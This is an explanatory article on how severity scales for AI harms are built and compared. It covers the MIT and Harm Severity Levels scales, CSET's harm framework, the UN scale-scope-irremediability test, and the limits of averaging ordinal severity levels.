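# Harm scales for AI risk: how severity is scored and how outcomes are compared

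## What a harm scale is and what it is used for

A harm scale is an ordered list of a few severity levels, from trivial to catastrophic, used to classify the damage that an AI system has done or might do. Each level has an anchor, which is a number, description or example that shows scorers what belongs there. Scales often have separate anchors for each harm category, such as physical harm, financial loss or loss of privacy, because a broken leg and a leaked medical record can't be measured in the same unit.

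MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, publishes a scale with five levels and ten harm categories. The anchors for two of the categories are as follows.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
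| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and above |

(The published bands skip losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.)

In 2019 criminals used a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person, to take €220,000 from a British firm. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, cites the case as an example of intentional harm. The loss is between $10,000 and $1 million, which puts it at level 2 of 5, "minor". The same five levels must also cover the collapse of the world economy, which leaves few of them for the losses of one company. Other scales divide the range differently. The Harm Severity Levels (HSL) of the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, for instance, have six levels.

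### Hazard, harm, incident and risk

Safety engineers describe the path to an injury as a chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) adopts this chain from ISO 12100, a standard for machinery design. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface or a heavy load. A hazardous situation arises when a person is exposed to the hazard, and harm is the injury or damage that may result. In the fraud case, the hazard is software that can imitate a real person, the hazardous situation begins when a criminal uses that software against a firm, and the harm is the loss of €220,000.

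Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. Likelihood is how probable the harm is, usually within a stated period. Risk combines the two. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that advanced AI is safe, gives this as the standard definition in safety engineering. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example that an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk if the plant is in a densely populated area, even if the explosion is no more probable.

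A hazard becomes a risk that an organisation can rank only when an assessor adds a likelihood and a severity. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose output encodes bias that disproportionately harms or benefits certain groups. The bias is the hazard, and the assessor assigns a severity of "critical" for incitement or discrimination that may injure several people.

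"Incident" is the least settled of these words, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Perset and Aranda define an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", whereas engineers use "hazard" for a source of danger. Under their definitions, a near miss is a hazard and not an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts both alleged harms and near harms as incidents.

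An earlier CSET scale, which the AI Incident Database still displays, counts harm as "severe" when a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A death and a near miss get the same level, so readers cannot tell from the score which occurred. It therefore helps to score realised harm (damage that has occurred) separately from potential harm (damage that could have occurred or still could).

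CSET's later framework further divides potential harm into probable, implied and speculative harm. A harm is probable when a system is in use and identifiable people already face the danger. It is implied when evidence supports it but nobody has shown it in a deployed system, as with a study in which an AI trained on common X-ray data under-diagnosed some groups of patients. It is speculative when the system does not exist, as with an American AI that controls nuclear weapons. All three kinds can occur at any severity level, and speculative harms are often at the highest.

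### What arithmetic the levels allow

The numbers 1 to 5 look like quantities, but the arithmetic they allow depends on the rule used to assign them. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946), a short article by the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, defines measurement as the assignment of numerals to things according to rules. Its vocabulary is still in use. The article distinguishes four types of scale, all of which appear in a typical incident report.

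| Type | What the numbers establish | Stevens's examples | Statistics it adds | In an incident report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same or different | Numbers on football players | Most frequent class | Harm category |
| Ordinal | Also which is greater | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles | Severity level |
| Interval | Also equal differences | Temperature in Centigrade, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation | Date of the event |
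| Ratio | Also equal ratios, with a true zero | Length, weight, counts of objects | Coefficient of variation (spread relative to the mean) | Deaths, dollars lost |

Stevens's test for a statistic is whether conclusions based on it still hold when the numbers are replaced by another, equally good set. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses the example of length, which can be recorded in inches or centimetres. A conclusion that held in only one of these units would be about the unit. An ordinal scale allows a much wider range of changes, because any relabelling that keeps the order is equally good.

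Suppose that two AI systems have each caused two incidents. System A caused one at level 1, with a loss of $5,000, and one at level 3, with a loss of $50 million. System B caused two at level 2, with a loss of $500,000 each. A did about fifty times as much damage in dollars, but the levels average 2 for both systems, so they appear equally harmful. If the levels are renumbered 1, 2 and 10, which keeps their order, A averages 5.5 and B averages 2, so A appears more harmful. If they are renumbered 1, 9 and 10, A still averages 5.5 but B averages 9, so B appears more harmful. Which system appears worse therefore depends on the numbers chosen for the levels, even though the incidents are the same.

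Some comparisons hold under every relabelling. System A's worst incident is still worse than any that system B caused. The share of incidents at or above any given level also stays the same; for example, half of A's incidents reached level 3 and none of B's did.

Multiplying a level number by a probability is no more reliable than averaging level numbers. A 50% chance of a level 1 loss scores 0.5, and a 10% chance of a level 4 loss scores 0.4, which ranks the trivial loss as the larger risk. Using the dollar bands instead, the expected loss is less than $5,000 for the first and at least $10 million for the second. Risk matrices, which assign a rating to each pair of likelihood and severity levels, have the same problem when the rating is a product of level numbers.

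An analyst can still add and average harm levels after giving each one a value, in dollars, lives or some other unit of badness, which critics can then dispute. The values can't simply be taken from the labels. Stevens conceded that psychologists averaged ordinal scores all the time, often with fruitful results, and thought that outlawing the practice "would probably serve no good purpose". But he warned that such averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Statisticians have since attacked Stevens's typology as a whole. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object that people who apply it neglect both the classical criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis.

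That dispute doesn't need to be settled here, because harm scales have plainly unequal steps and so fail even the lenient version of the test. On the MIT scale for physical harm, the step from level 2 to level 3 separates bad injuries from the first deaths, while level 4 alone covers up to a million casualties. Averaging levels also treats the step from $1 million to $100 million as no bigger than the step from $10,000 to $1 million.

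Researchers still average the levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's reasoning between rounds. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 points across the five levels of the MIT scale according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. Mean severity was 3.49 out of 5 for both AI systems with dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics (the race between developers or states). But the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and competitive dynamics 16.6%. The uncertainty intervals around those two figures overlap, so the gap may not be real, but if it is, the mean doesn't show it. The spread of points is more informative than the mean and requires no assumption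 about the distance between levels.

### Why analysts use levels anyway

Deaths and dollars can be counted, and sorting those counts into five bins loses information. Analysts accept the loss because nobody has the counts for most AI harms. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI harms as limited for the vast majority of risks. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that where precise scores do exist, they are often arbitrary, and that ranking harms at least doesn't require scorers to claim more than they know. They note that curators of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings. But scorers can disagree about ordinal ratings too, so a coarse scale reduces how much they need to know without ensuring that they agree.

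Another reason to use a harm scale is that harms differ in kind. Perset and Aranda observe that one can count lost money or affected people, but that reputational and psychological harm are hard to count. When each level is described in words, an assessor can rate a rigged election and a power cut on the same five-level scale. Saeri and colleagues say that they needed a rubric of this kind to get estimates across diverse areas of harm, but they acknowledge that the outcomes described at one level may not be equally bad. Their top level includes both a million deaths and authoritarian lock-in (a dictatorship that nobody can remove), and they say that lock-in may be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths.

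Levels also let an official act on a "level 4" case before reading the file and compare it with last month's cases. The OECD wants comparable reports for much the same purpose. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for use across countries and considers severity among the details of harm. Too few levels defeat the purpose, though. Vei and colleagues note that a choice between only "minor" and "severe" can miss the difference between a life-threatening misdiagnosis and a small bias in advertising.

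### Sorting incidents, judging futures, triggering duties

Harm scales have three main uses, and the same five levels do a different job in each.

The oldest use of harm scales is to sort incidents that have already happened. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* presents a tracker that classifies about 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. A language model reads the reports and assigns the severity levels. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's ability to know what is true) and child sexual exploitation, and now has 13 harm categories. The tracker rates incidents one at a time, so it does not capture harm that builds up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

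Assessors also apply the levels to harm that has not happened, but then they must also estimate the probability of each level, as the experts in the Delphi survey did. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations add no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the anchors could move a risk across the 10% threshold. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compares the survey's ratings with the AI risks that large companies acknowledge and finds no relation between how severe the experts think a risk is and whether companies mention it.

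Finally, a severity level can trigger a duty to report an incident, call in a regulator or hold back a product. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes risk assessment as a way to rank risks and to check whether they cross a threshold that demands action. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) built a set of criteria for referring incidents to international coordination, one of which requires a severity of level 4. They tried the criteria on ten incidents. A wave of non-consensual deepfake images and a pattern of psychological harm among chatbot users each scored level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none, although regulators had treated both as severe. The two cases qualified for referral only after the researchers pooled related incidents and judged them together. The exact position of a boundary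 matters much more when it triggers action than when a scale is used to sort past incidents, where a few misclassified cases are tolerable.

### Scales that grade something other than harm

Several other scales in AI policy use the same words as harm scales but measure different things, such as what a model can do. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators compare AI with human abilities, according to the OECD's page *Definition of AI Incidents*. The AI safety levels that the developer Anthropic introduced in 2023 tie stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that some developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from their models. "High" here refers to abilities such as running an operation from end to end or finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, which a model can have without having harmed anyone.

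A system can also cause great harm without doing anything that would rank high on a capability scale. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-prediction system that wrongly marked thousands of families as benefit cheats and, in CSET's account, pushed thousands of households into debt. Capability does affect potential harm, since a model that cannot write working malware is unlikely to cause much damage through malware. But inferring a severity level from a capability level also requires an argument about users, safeguards and victims.

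The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by their intended use, before they have done anything. It bans some practices outright, imposes heavy requirements on "high-risk" uses such as software that screens job applicants, and imposes fewer on most other systems. MIT therefore classifies each incident in its tracker twice, once by the Act's risk level and once by severity of harm. A high-risk hiring tool may cause an incident with a severity of level 1. The Act also sets a harm threshold in its definition of a "serious incident", which is based on outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

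## The criteria by which severity is judged

Most frameworks judge the severity of a harm by the same criteria: what kind of harm it is, how grave it is for each person, how many people suffer it, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, who bears it and how vulnerable they are.

The Dutch benefits scandal shows how much a scorer can miss by looking at only one of these criteria. A score based only on the money the families lost would leave out the time they spent in debt, which repayment could not give back. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, report that immigrant families were disproportionately accused because the tax authority's model treated a second nationality as a high-risk factor. The total in euros would not show this disparity, since it could have been the same if the errors had fallen at random.

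### CSET's AI Harm Framework

Hoffmann and Frase's paper introduced CSET's AI Harm Framework, a template that organisations adapt to their own records of incidents. An AI harm has four elements under this framework:

1. an entity, meaning a person, place or thing, that experienced
2. a harm event or a harm issue, with a direct link to the behaviour of
3. an AI system, where
4. the direct link means that the harm would not have occurred without that behaviour.

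A harm event is a realised harm, and a harm issue is a potential harm with a reasonable probability of occurring.

The requirement of a direct link to AI excludes some accidents that involve AI systems. In 2017 a driverless metro train in Delhi crashed into a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. Hoffmann and Frase do not count this as an AI harm because the train's AI played no part in the crash. However, the AI need not be the only cause of a harm, and it need not malfunction. Deepfake pornography made with a working image generator counts as an AI harm.

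The framework divides harms into tangible and intangible. A tangible harm is material, such as a broken arm or lost income, so a third party can observe it and verify it afterwards. An intangible harm, such as psychological damage or a violation of privacy, is not directly observable. A child who sees a violent video may cry, but the tears are only a sign of the harm, which could occur without them.

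In reviewing about 100 incidents, CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harms than tangible ones, and they identified death most consistently. In one of the harder cases, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball during a match in October 2020. Some people would call that an inconvenience, and others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

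The division between tangible and intangible harms reflects how reliably people can detect them and doesn't rank them by severity. In the version of the framework that CSET applies to the AI Incident Database, scraped skin is a tangible harm and a violation of human rights is an intangible one. The harm categories don't rank severity either, since a scraped knee and the 346 deaths in the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019 both fall under "harm to physical health or safety".

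Hoffmann and Frase left severity and "spread" (how widely a harm reaches) to later versions of the framework. They said research on how to measure both was continuing, particularly for intangible harms. As of August 2026, CSET still described both as future additions. In the meantime, users can record quantities such as the number of people injured or the size of a loss. A scorer can therefore use the framework to determine whether a harm exists and what kind it is, but needs other criteria to choose its severity level.

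### Scale, scope and irremediability

Human-rights law offers a test of severity in the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Companies are to judge the severity of their impacts by "their scale, scope and irremediable character". A small firm may have simpler procedures than a large one, but if its impacts are severe, its measures must be proportionate to them.

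In *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide to the principles, the United Nations explains the three terms:

- **Scale** is the gravity of the impact.
- **Scope** is the number of individuals whom it affects or will affect, including people whom a delayed effect, such as pollution, reaches later.
- **Irremediability** is any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before.

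Compensation counts only to the extent that it restores what was lost. A refund may fully restore what the victim of an online fraud lost, but a payment of the same size to a bereaved family restores very little. A scorer who measured severity by the size of the settlement would give both harms the same score.

According to the UN Guiding Principles Reporting Framework's *Severe Human Rights Impact*, an impact can be severe because of just one of the three characteristics. A company therefore can't dismiss a death on the grounds that it affected only one person. The drawback is that this rule doesn't rank the harms that qualify as severe.

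The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) adapts the UN test to AI. HUDERIA is a voluntary method for assessing what an AI system could do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It uses the same three criteria, but calls the third "reversibility", and adds questions for the assessor under each. Its scope criterion covers the time frame of the impact as well as the number of people affected, so it includes duration, which is not a separate criterion in the UN test.

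Vulnerability is relevant to all three criteria. The assessor considers who would suffer the harm more acutely (scale), what proportion of a group the system would reach (scope) and who would need the most help to recover (reversibility). The Council of Europe gives the example of a model that allocates public benefits, to which people of low socio-economic status may be highly exposed. These are different questions, and a poor family may be worse off on each. But an assessor who adds up points for the three criteria could count the family's poverty three times. A written reason beside each rating would at least make this visible.

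### Anthropic's dimensions and an earlier engineering scale

Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) lists five dimensions of harm: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy, which covers effects on personal decisions and freedoms. For each dimension, the company considers factors such as likelihood, scale, affected populations, duration, causality, the technology's contribution and the feasibility of mitigation.

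Of the factors in Anthropic's framework, only scale, affected populations and duration concern severity, and Anthropic does not define them. Likelihood is the other component of risk. Causality and technology contribution appear to concern how far the AI is responsible, and mitigation feasibility what anyone can do about the problem. The published list omits reversibility, although "mitigation feasibility" might cover part of it. Mixing these factors makes sense if the purpose is to decide which safeguards to build, and *Building safeguards for Claude* describes the framework as a structured lens "rather than a formal grading system". Anyone using it as a harm scale would have to define the levels themselves.

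*Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) gives advice for the AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was then preparing. It uses a five-level impact scale, from "very low" to "very high", taken from NIST's guidance on risks to information systems. An event rates "high" if it has a severe or catastrophic effect on an organisation's operations or assets, on individuals, on other organisations or on society. Loss of life qualifies, and so does an organisation's inability to perform one of its primary functions. An event rates "very high" if it has several such effects.

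The list of harms that accompanies the scale reflects the scale's origin in information security. It includes damage to the organisation's own reputation and staff morale alongside damage to health and fundamental rights. The United Nations separates risks to a company from the company's human-rights risks, which are the risks it poses to other people.

Barrett and colleagues added factors that could lead to catastrophe for society, including failures that hit several critical services at once, bias that affects a large part of the population, and badly specified goals. These are mostly features of the system or its use, so they help an assessor foresee a severe harm but not judge how severe it would be. The paper also cites an OECD criterion, absent from the other lists, of whether people can choose not to be affected. For example, people can choose not to ride in a self-driving taxi but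 can't opt out of meeting one as pedestrians.

The same word can mean different things in different frameworks, as the table shows.

| Criterion | United Nations | Council of Europe | Anthropic | Barrett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity for each person | "Scale" | "Scale" | Possibly "scale" | Wording of the levels, from minor harm to loss of life |
| Number of people | "Scope" | "Scope" | "Scale" or "affected populations" | No numbers, but factors for harm across society |
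| Duration | Delayed effects, under "scope" | Under "scope" | "Duration" | Only for an organisation's loss of function |
| Reversibility | "Irremediability" | "Reversibility" | Not listed | Not listed |
| Vulnerability | Special attention to groups at heightened risk | Under all three criteria | Possibly "affected populations" | Groups open to disproportionate harm |

### Slight injuries to many, or deaths among a few

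The choice of criteria matters most when they conflict. Suppose a firm sells earphones whose AI volume control runs slightly too loud, and 200,000 users permanently lose a little of their hearing. Suppose also that an AI system in a hospital miscalculates drug doses and kills five patients. The earphone case is more severe if judged by the number of people harmed, and the hospital case is more severe if judged by the harm to each person.

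The deaths are far graver for each person than the earphone users' hearing loss, but the hearing loss affects 40,000 times as many people. Both harms are permanent, so duration doesn't separate them. The hearing loss is slightly less severe on reversibility, because a hearing aid can make up for part of it. Which harm ranks as more severe depends on how the scorer combines these facts.

| Rule | More severe |
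|---|---|
| Compare gravity for each person first | The deaths |
| Compare the number of people first | The hearing loss |
| Call a harm severe if it is severe on any one criterion | No ranking, since both can qualify |
| Add up the years of healthy life lost | The hearing loss, on the assumptions below |

To apply the last rule, we can assume that everyone involved had 40 years left to live and that a year with slight hearing loss is 1% worse than a year in full health. The five people who died lose 200 healthy years in total. Each person with hearing loss loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years, which adds up to 80,000. The 1% is a guess, but the deaths would come out worse only if it were below 0.0025%, so a scorer who accepts this way of counting hardly needs to argue about the exact figure.

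A harder question is whether to add up harms to different people at all. Some people hold that no number of slight hearing losses is as bad as one death, so they have to accept that a single death is worse than slight hearing loss in every person alive. People who do add harms have to accept that enough trivial ones, such as a minute's ringing in the ears, are worse than a massacre. The Council of Europe suggests that assessors may consider both grave effects on a few people and mild effects on many, but it doesn't specify how many mild effects equal a grave one.

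On a scale with written levels, the wording determines which outcome ranks as more severe, often without anyone having argued for that ranking. On the scale that Barrett and colleagues adapted, the deaths rate "high". The hearing loss rates "moderate" at most if the scorer looks only at harm to individuals, because those levels depend on how serious the harm is, not on how many people it affects. On the MIT harm scale, the ranking depends on what "casualties" means. If it means only deaths, the five patients are at level 3 and the hearing loss, as a minor injury, is at level 1. If it includes the injured, as it often does in ordinary use, the 200,000 people with hearing loss are at level 4, above the five deaths.

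Vulnerability could change the result again. If the 200,000 users were small children learning to speak, the same hearing loss might hold back their speech and schooling, and "slight" would be the wrong word. A record that gives the facts under each criterion is therefore more useful than one that gives only a level, because readers who weigh the criteria differently can work out their own ranking.

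### Harms that the criteria miss

Slow harms are easy to miss because each step is small. Barrett and colleagues use the term "accumulated risk" for small harms that add up over time to a major one. Suppose a news feed leaves each of its users slightly worse informed every month. A scorer who rates each month separately, as the MIT tracker rates incidents, would give every month the lowest severity level and miss the total harm. HUDERIA addresses this by having assessors consider cumulative effects on present and future people, including the effects of several systems running side by side.

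The direct link in CSET's framework is also hard to apply when many systems contribute to a harm. If ten news feeds mislead the public and any nine would have done the same damage, removing one feed would not have prevented it. No single feed therefore passes the test, even though the ten together caused the harm. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating the ten feeds as one case, but must first notice the pattern.

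Some harms cause other harms. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives the example of mass unemployment from automation, which might lead to political instability and the breakdown of society. A score that counted only lost wages would miss the larger part of the harm. Chin notes that researchers often neglect these second-order effects. The paper also summarises criteria from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that go beyond the UN test, including how fast a harm develops and whether it compounds or cascades. Speed matters because there is little time to contain a harm that spreads in hours.

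*Risk of What*, a paper on the scope of AI safety assessment, argues that assessors should include psychological harm but not systemic harm as such, because engineers would otherwise have to guard against many undesirable outcomes that their existing methods can't identify or evaluate. That limit is sensible for a team that certifies one product. But a government that relies on the team's assessment still needs someone else to look for systemic harm, because a low severity level would not show that there is none.

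Harm to animals has no clear place in these frameworks. The UN test and HUDERIA cover harm to people and their institutions, and Anthropic's five dimensions don't mention animals or the environment. CSET lists the natural environment among the entities that can suffer harm, and Barrett and colleagues list environmental impacts, but neither list mentions animals. If an AI ventilation system failed and 10,000 hens died of heat, a scorer could record the farmer's financial loss. That figure would depend on the price of hens and would be the same whether they died quickly or slowly. CSET's users may define "entity" for themselves, so they could add animals, but they would then need a way to compare an animal's suffering with a person's.

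The lists of harmed parties also omit AI systems. A scorer can see that a hen is in distress, but people disagree about whether AI systems have any experiences or interests. To count harm to AI systems, a framework would need a criterion for deciding which systems, if any, have either, and none of these frameworks has one.

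## How the levels are drawn and matched across kinds of harm

To turn criteria into a scale, designers have to decide where each level begins and which losses of money, jobs or freedom belong at the same level as a given number of deaths. The HSL's designers started from deaths and matched the other harms to them, while the MIT harm scale has separate anchors for each harm category.

### How the Harm Severity Levels are derived

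*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from the aerospace and nuclear industries to AI. Probabilistic risk assessment traces the chains of events that could lead to an accident, then estimates how likely each chain is and how bad its outcome would be. The HSL covers the severity estimate.

The boundaries between its six levels come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it: 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89, 144 and so on. Wisakanto and colleagues start with the eighth number, 21, and keep multiplying by the next one. The upper end of level *n*, in deaths, is therefore

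F(8) × F(9) × … × F(*n* + 7),

where F(8) is the eighth Fibonacci number. The upper end of each level is also the lower end of the next, so five products separate six levels.

| Level | Product | Deaths at which the level begins | Examples given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | None | 1 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 21 | 20 | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 21 × 34 = 714 | 700 | The 9/11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
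| 4 Devastating | 714 × 55 = 39,270 | 40,000 | The Iraq War, Brexit |
| 5 Extreme | 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030 | 3.5 million | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320 | 500 million | A third world war |

Level 6 has no upper limit. Multiplying once more would give about 117 billion deaths, roughly fourteen times the number of people alive.

The formula is less objective than it looks, because Wisakanto and colleagues chose the starting number to give "meaningful and practical scales for harm severity". The Fibonacci numbers determine the spacing between levels, but the position of the scale depends on a judgment about which disasters belong together. If they had started one place earlier in the sequence, with 13, the boundaries would be 13, 273, 9,282, about 510,000 and about 45 million deaths. If they had started one place later, with 34, the top level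 would begin at 5.6 billion deaths.

### Why the steps widen

Level 3 begins at 34 times as many deaths as level 2. The multipliers for the next three levels are 55, 89 and 144, each about 1.6 times the one before. The HSL is "superexponential" because its multiplier grows, whereas an exponential scale has a constant multiplier.

Wisakanto and colleagues say this growth reflects how the effects of AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a threat to civilisation. That is a good reason for a scale to cover everything from one death to hundreds of millions, but a constant multiplier could cover the same range. Multiplying 21 by about 70 four times also gives 503 million, with boundaries near 1,500, 103,000 and 7.2 million in between. The appendix that defines the HSL cites no incident data that would favour either spacing.

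A better practical argument for widening steps is that they allow finer distinctions among smaller disasters, which are more common and easier to count. An accident that killed 900 people is at level 3 on the HSL, but would share level 2 with a plane crash if the multiplier were constant. Wide levels suit the top of the scale because the estimates there are poor. Nobody can forecast whether an engineered pandemic would kill 20 million people or 60 million, and an assessor who uses the HSL doesn't need to, because both are at level 5. Wisakanto and colleagues similarly defend broad bands because an exact figure for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise.

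The drawback is that outcomes with very different death tolls can share a level. Level 5 includes both 4 million deaths and 400 million. A safeguard that cut a pandemic's death toll from 400 million to 4 million would save 396 million lives without changing the pandemic's severity level.

Widening steps also make the level numbers harder to use. Going up one level on the HSL can mean 35 times as many deaths or more than 140 times as many, depending on the starting level. With a constant multiplier, each step would mean about 70 times as many deaths, so the level numbers would at least track the logarithm of the death toll.

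### The MIT scale's anchors

The MIT harm scale grew out of the language-model tool behind MIT's incident tracker, as Mylius (2025) describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*. Mylius based ten harm categories on those in CSET's framework. That framework had no severity levels, so Mylius gave each category five, with numbers where the harm could be counted. If "casualties" means deaths, the anchors for four of the categories are as follows.

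| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democratic norms | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | No impact, or minor violations | No breach, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns | Breach of identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, undermined institutions | The same for up to 1 million people |
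| 4 Severe | 100 to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of democratic institutions, authoritarian takeover | More than 1 million people, or a collapse of privacy across society |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million | $100 billion and above | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

The same harm can be at quite different levels on the two scales. The 346 deaths in the Boeing 737 Max crashes are at level 4 of 5 on the MIT scale and level 2 of 6 on the HSL. An event that killed 2 million people would be at the top of the MIT scale but two levels below the top of the HSL. Readers therefore learn very little from hearing that an incident was "level 4" or "severe" unless they know which scale was used.

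The two scales also divide their ranges differently. MIT's level 4 covers 100 to a million deaths, a range the HSL splits among three levels. The MIT scale makes finer distinctions at the lower end, with two levels for harms that kill nobody. The HSL begins at one death or $10 million of damage, so the deepfake fraud that cost a British firm €220,000 would not reach its lowest level. This difference fits their purposes, since a database of incidents contains many small frauds and the HSL is meant for risks to society.

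Level 1 on the MIT scale, "negligible," includes incidents with no reported harm of the kind being scored, according to the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*. A count of negligible financial losses therefore includes incidents in which nobody lost any money.

MIT FutureTech's scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The gap appears for both property damage and financial loss, and Saeri and colleagues give the same limits in their paper on the expert survey, so it is more than a typing error on one web page. One careful scorer could reasonably put a $50 billion loss at level 4 and another at level 5.

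Under the financial anchors, the level also depends on what counts as one incident. If a chatbot tricks one pensioner out of $9,000, the loss is negligible on this scale (level 1), even if it was all the pensioner had. If it tricks 20,000 pensioners out of $9,000 each, the total loss is $180 million, which is level 4 if the database records one incident, but each fraud is level 1 if the database records them separately.

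### The price of a death on each scale

Each scale implies an exchange rate between money and lives. To find it, one can divide the amount of money at which a level begins by the number of deaths at which it begins. (MIT's levels 1 and 2 involve no deaths, so they have no such rate.)

| Level | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| HSL 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
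| HSL 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| HSL 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| HSL 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| HSL 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $800,000 |
| MIT 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| MIT 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| MIT 5 | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The HSL values a death at $10 million at four of its six levels. This is close to the figures US regulators use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent.

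The $40 billion figure for HSL level 4 is probably missing a zero. At $400 billion, the rate would be $10 million, as at the levels on either side. The unemployment anchors also suggest a missing zero. Levels 1 to 4 begin at 300, 6,000, 200,000 and 12 million people out of work for a year or more. Dividing each level's dollar figure by its number of people gives about $33,000 to $35,000 per lost job at the first three levels, but only about $3,300 at level 4. In addition, Wisakanto and colleagues use Hurricane Katrina as an example of level 3, but it caused well over $100 billion of damage, which would put it at level 4 if that level began at $40 billion.

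The unemployment anchor for level 5, 15,000 people, also looks like a mistake, because it is lower than the anchor for level 3. The first four levels have about 300 lost jobs for each death, and at that ratio the level 5 anchor would be about a billion people unemployed.

The low rate at level 6 has a different explanation. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would correspond to $5,000 trillion, which is more than the value of everything that people own. Wisakanto and colleagues don't explain their figure of $400 trillion, but no financial anchor can go far above the world's total wealth. Deaths can keep rising beyond that point, so at the top of a scale financial anchors can't increase in proportion to physical ones.

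At the start of levels 3 and 4, the MIT scale equates one death with a tenth as much money as the HSL usually does. At the start of level 5, it equates one death with a hundredth as much, or $100,000. The amount falls between levels 4 and 5 because the threshold for deaths rises 10,000-fold while the financial threshold rises only 1,000-fold. There is also a gap between the financial bands for these two levels. Starting level 5 at $10 billion would close the gap but lower the amount further, to $10,000 per death. Extending level 4 up to $100 billion would close it and keep the amount at $100,000.

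These rates can reverse the order of two disasters. Suppose a faulty AI system shuts down payment networks and costs the world $120 billion without killing anyone, and an AI-designed pathogen kills 900,000 people. On the MIT scale, the payment failure is at level 5 and the pathogen at level 4. The payment failure is worse only if a life is worth less than about $133,000. On the HSL as published, both disasters are at level 4. If the published threshold for level 4 is missing a zero and should be $400 billion, the payment failure drops to level 3 and the pathogen ranks as worse.

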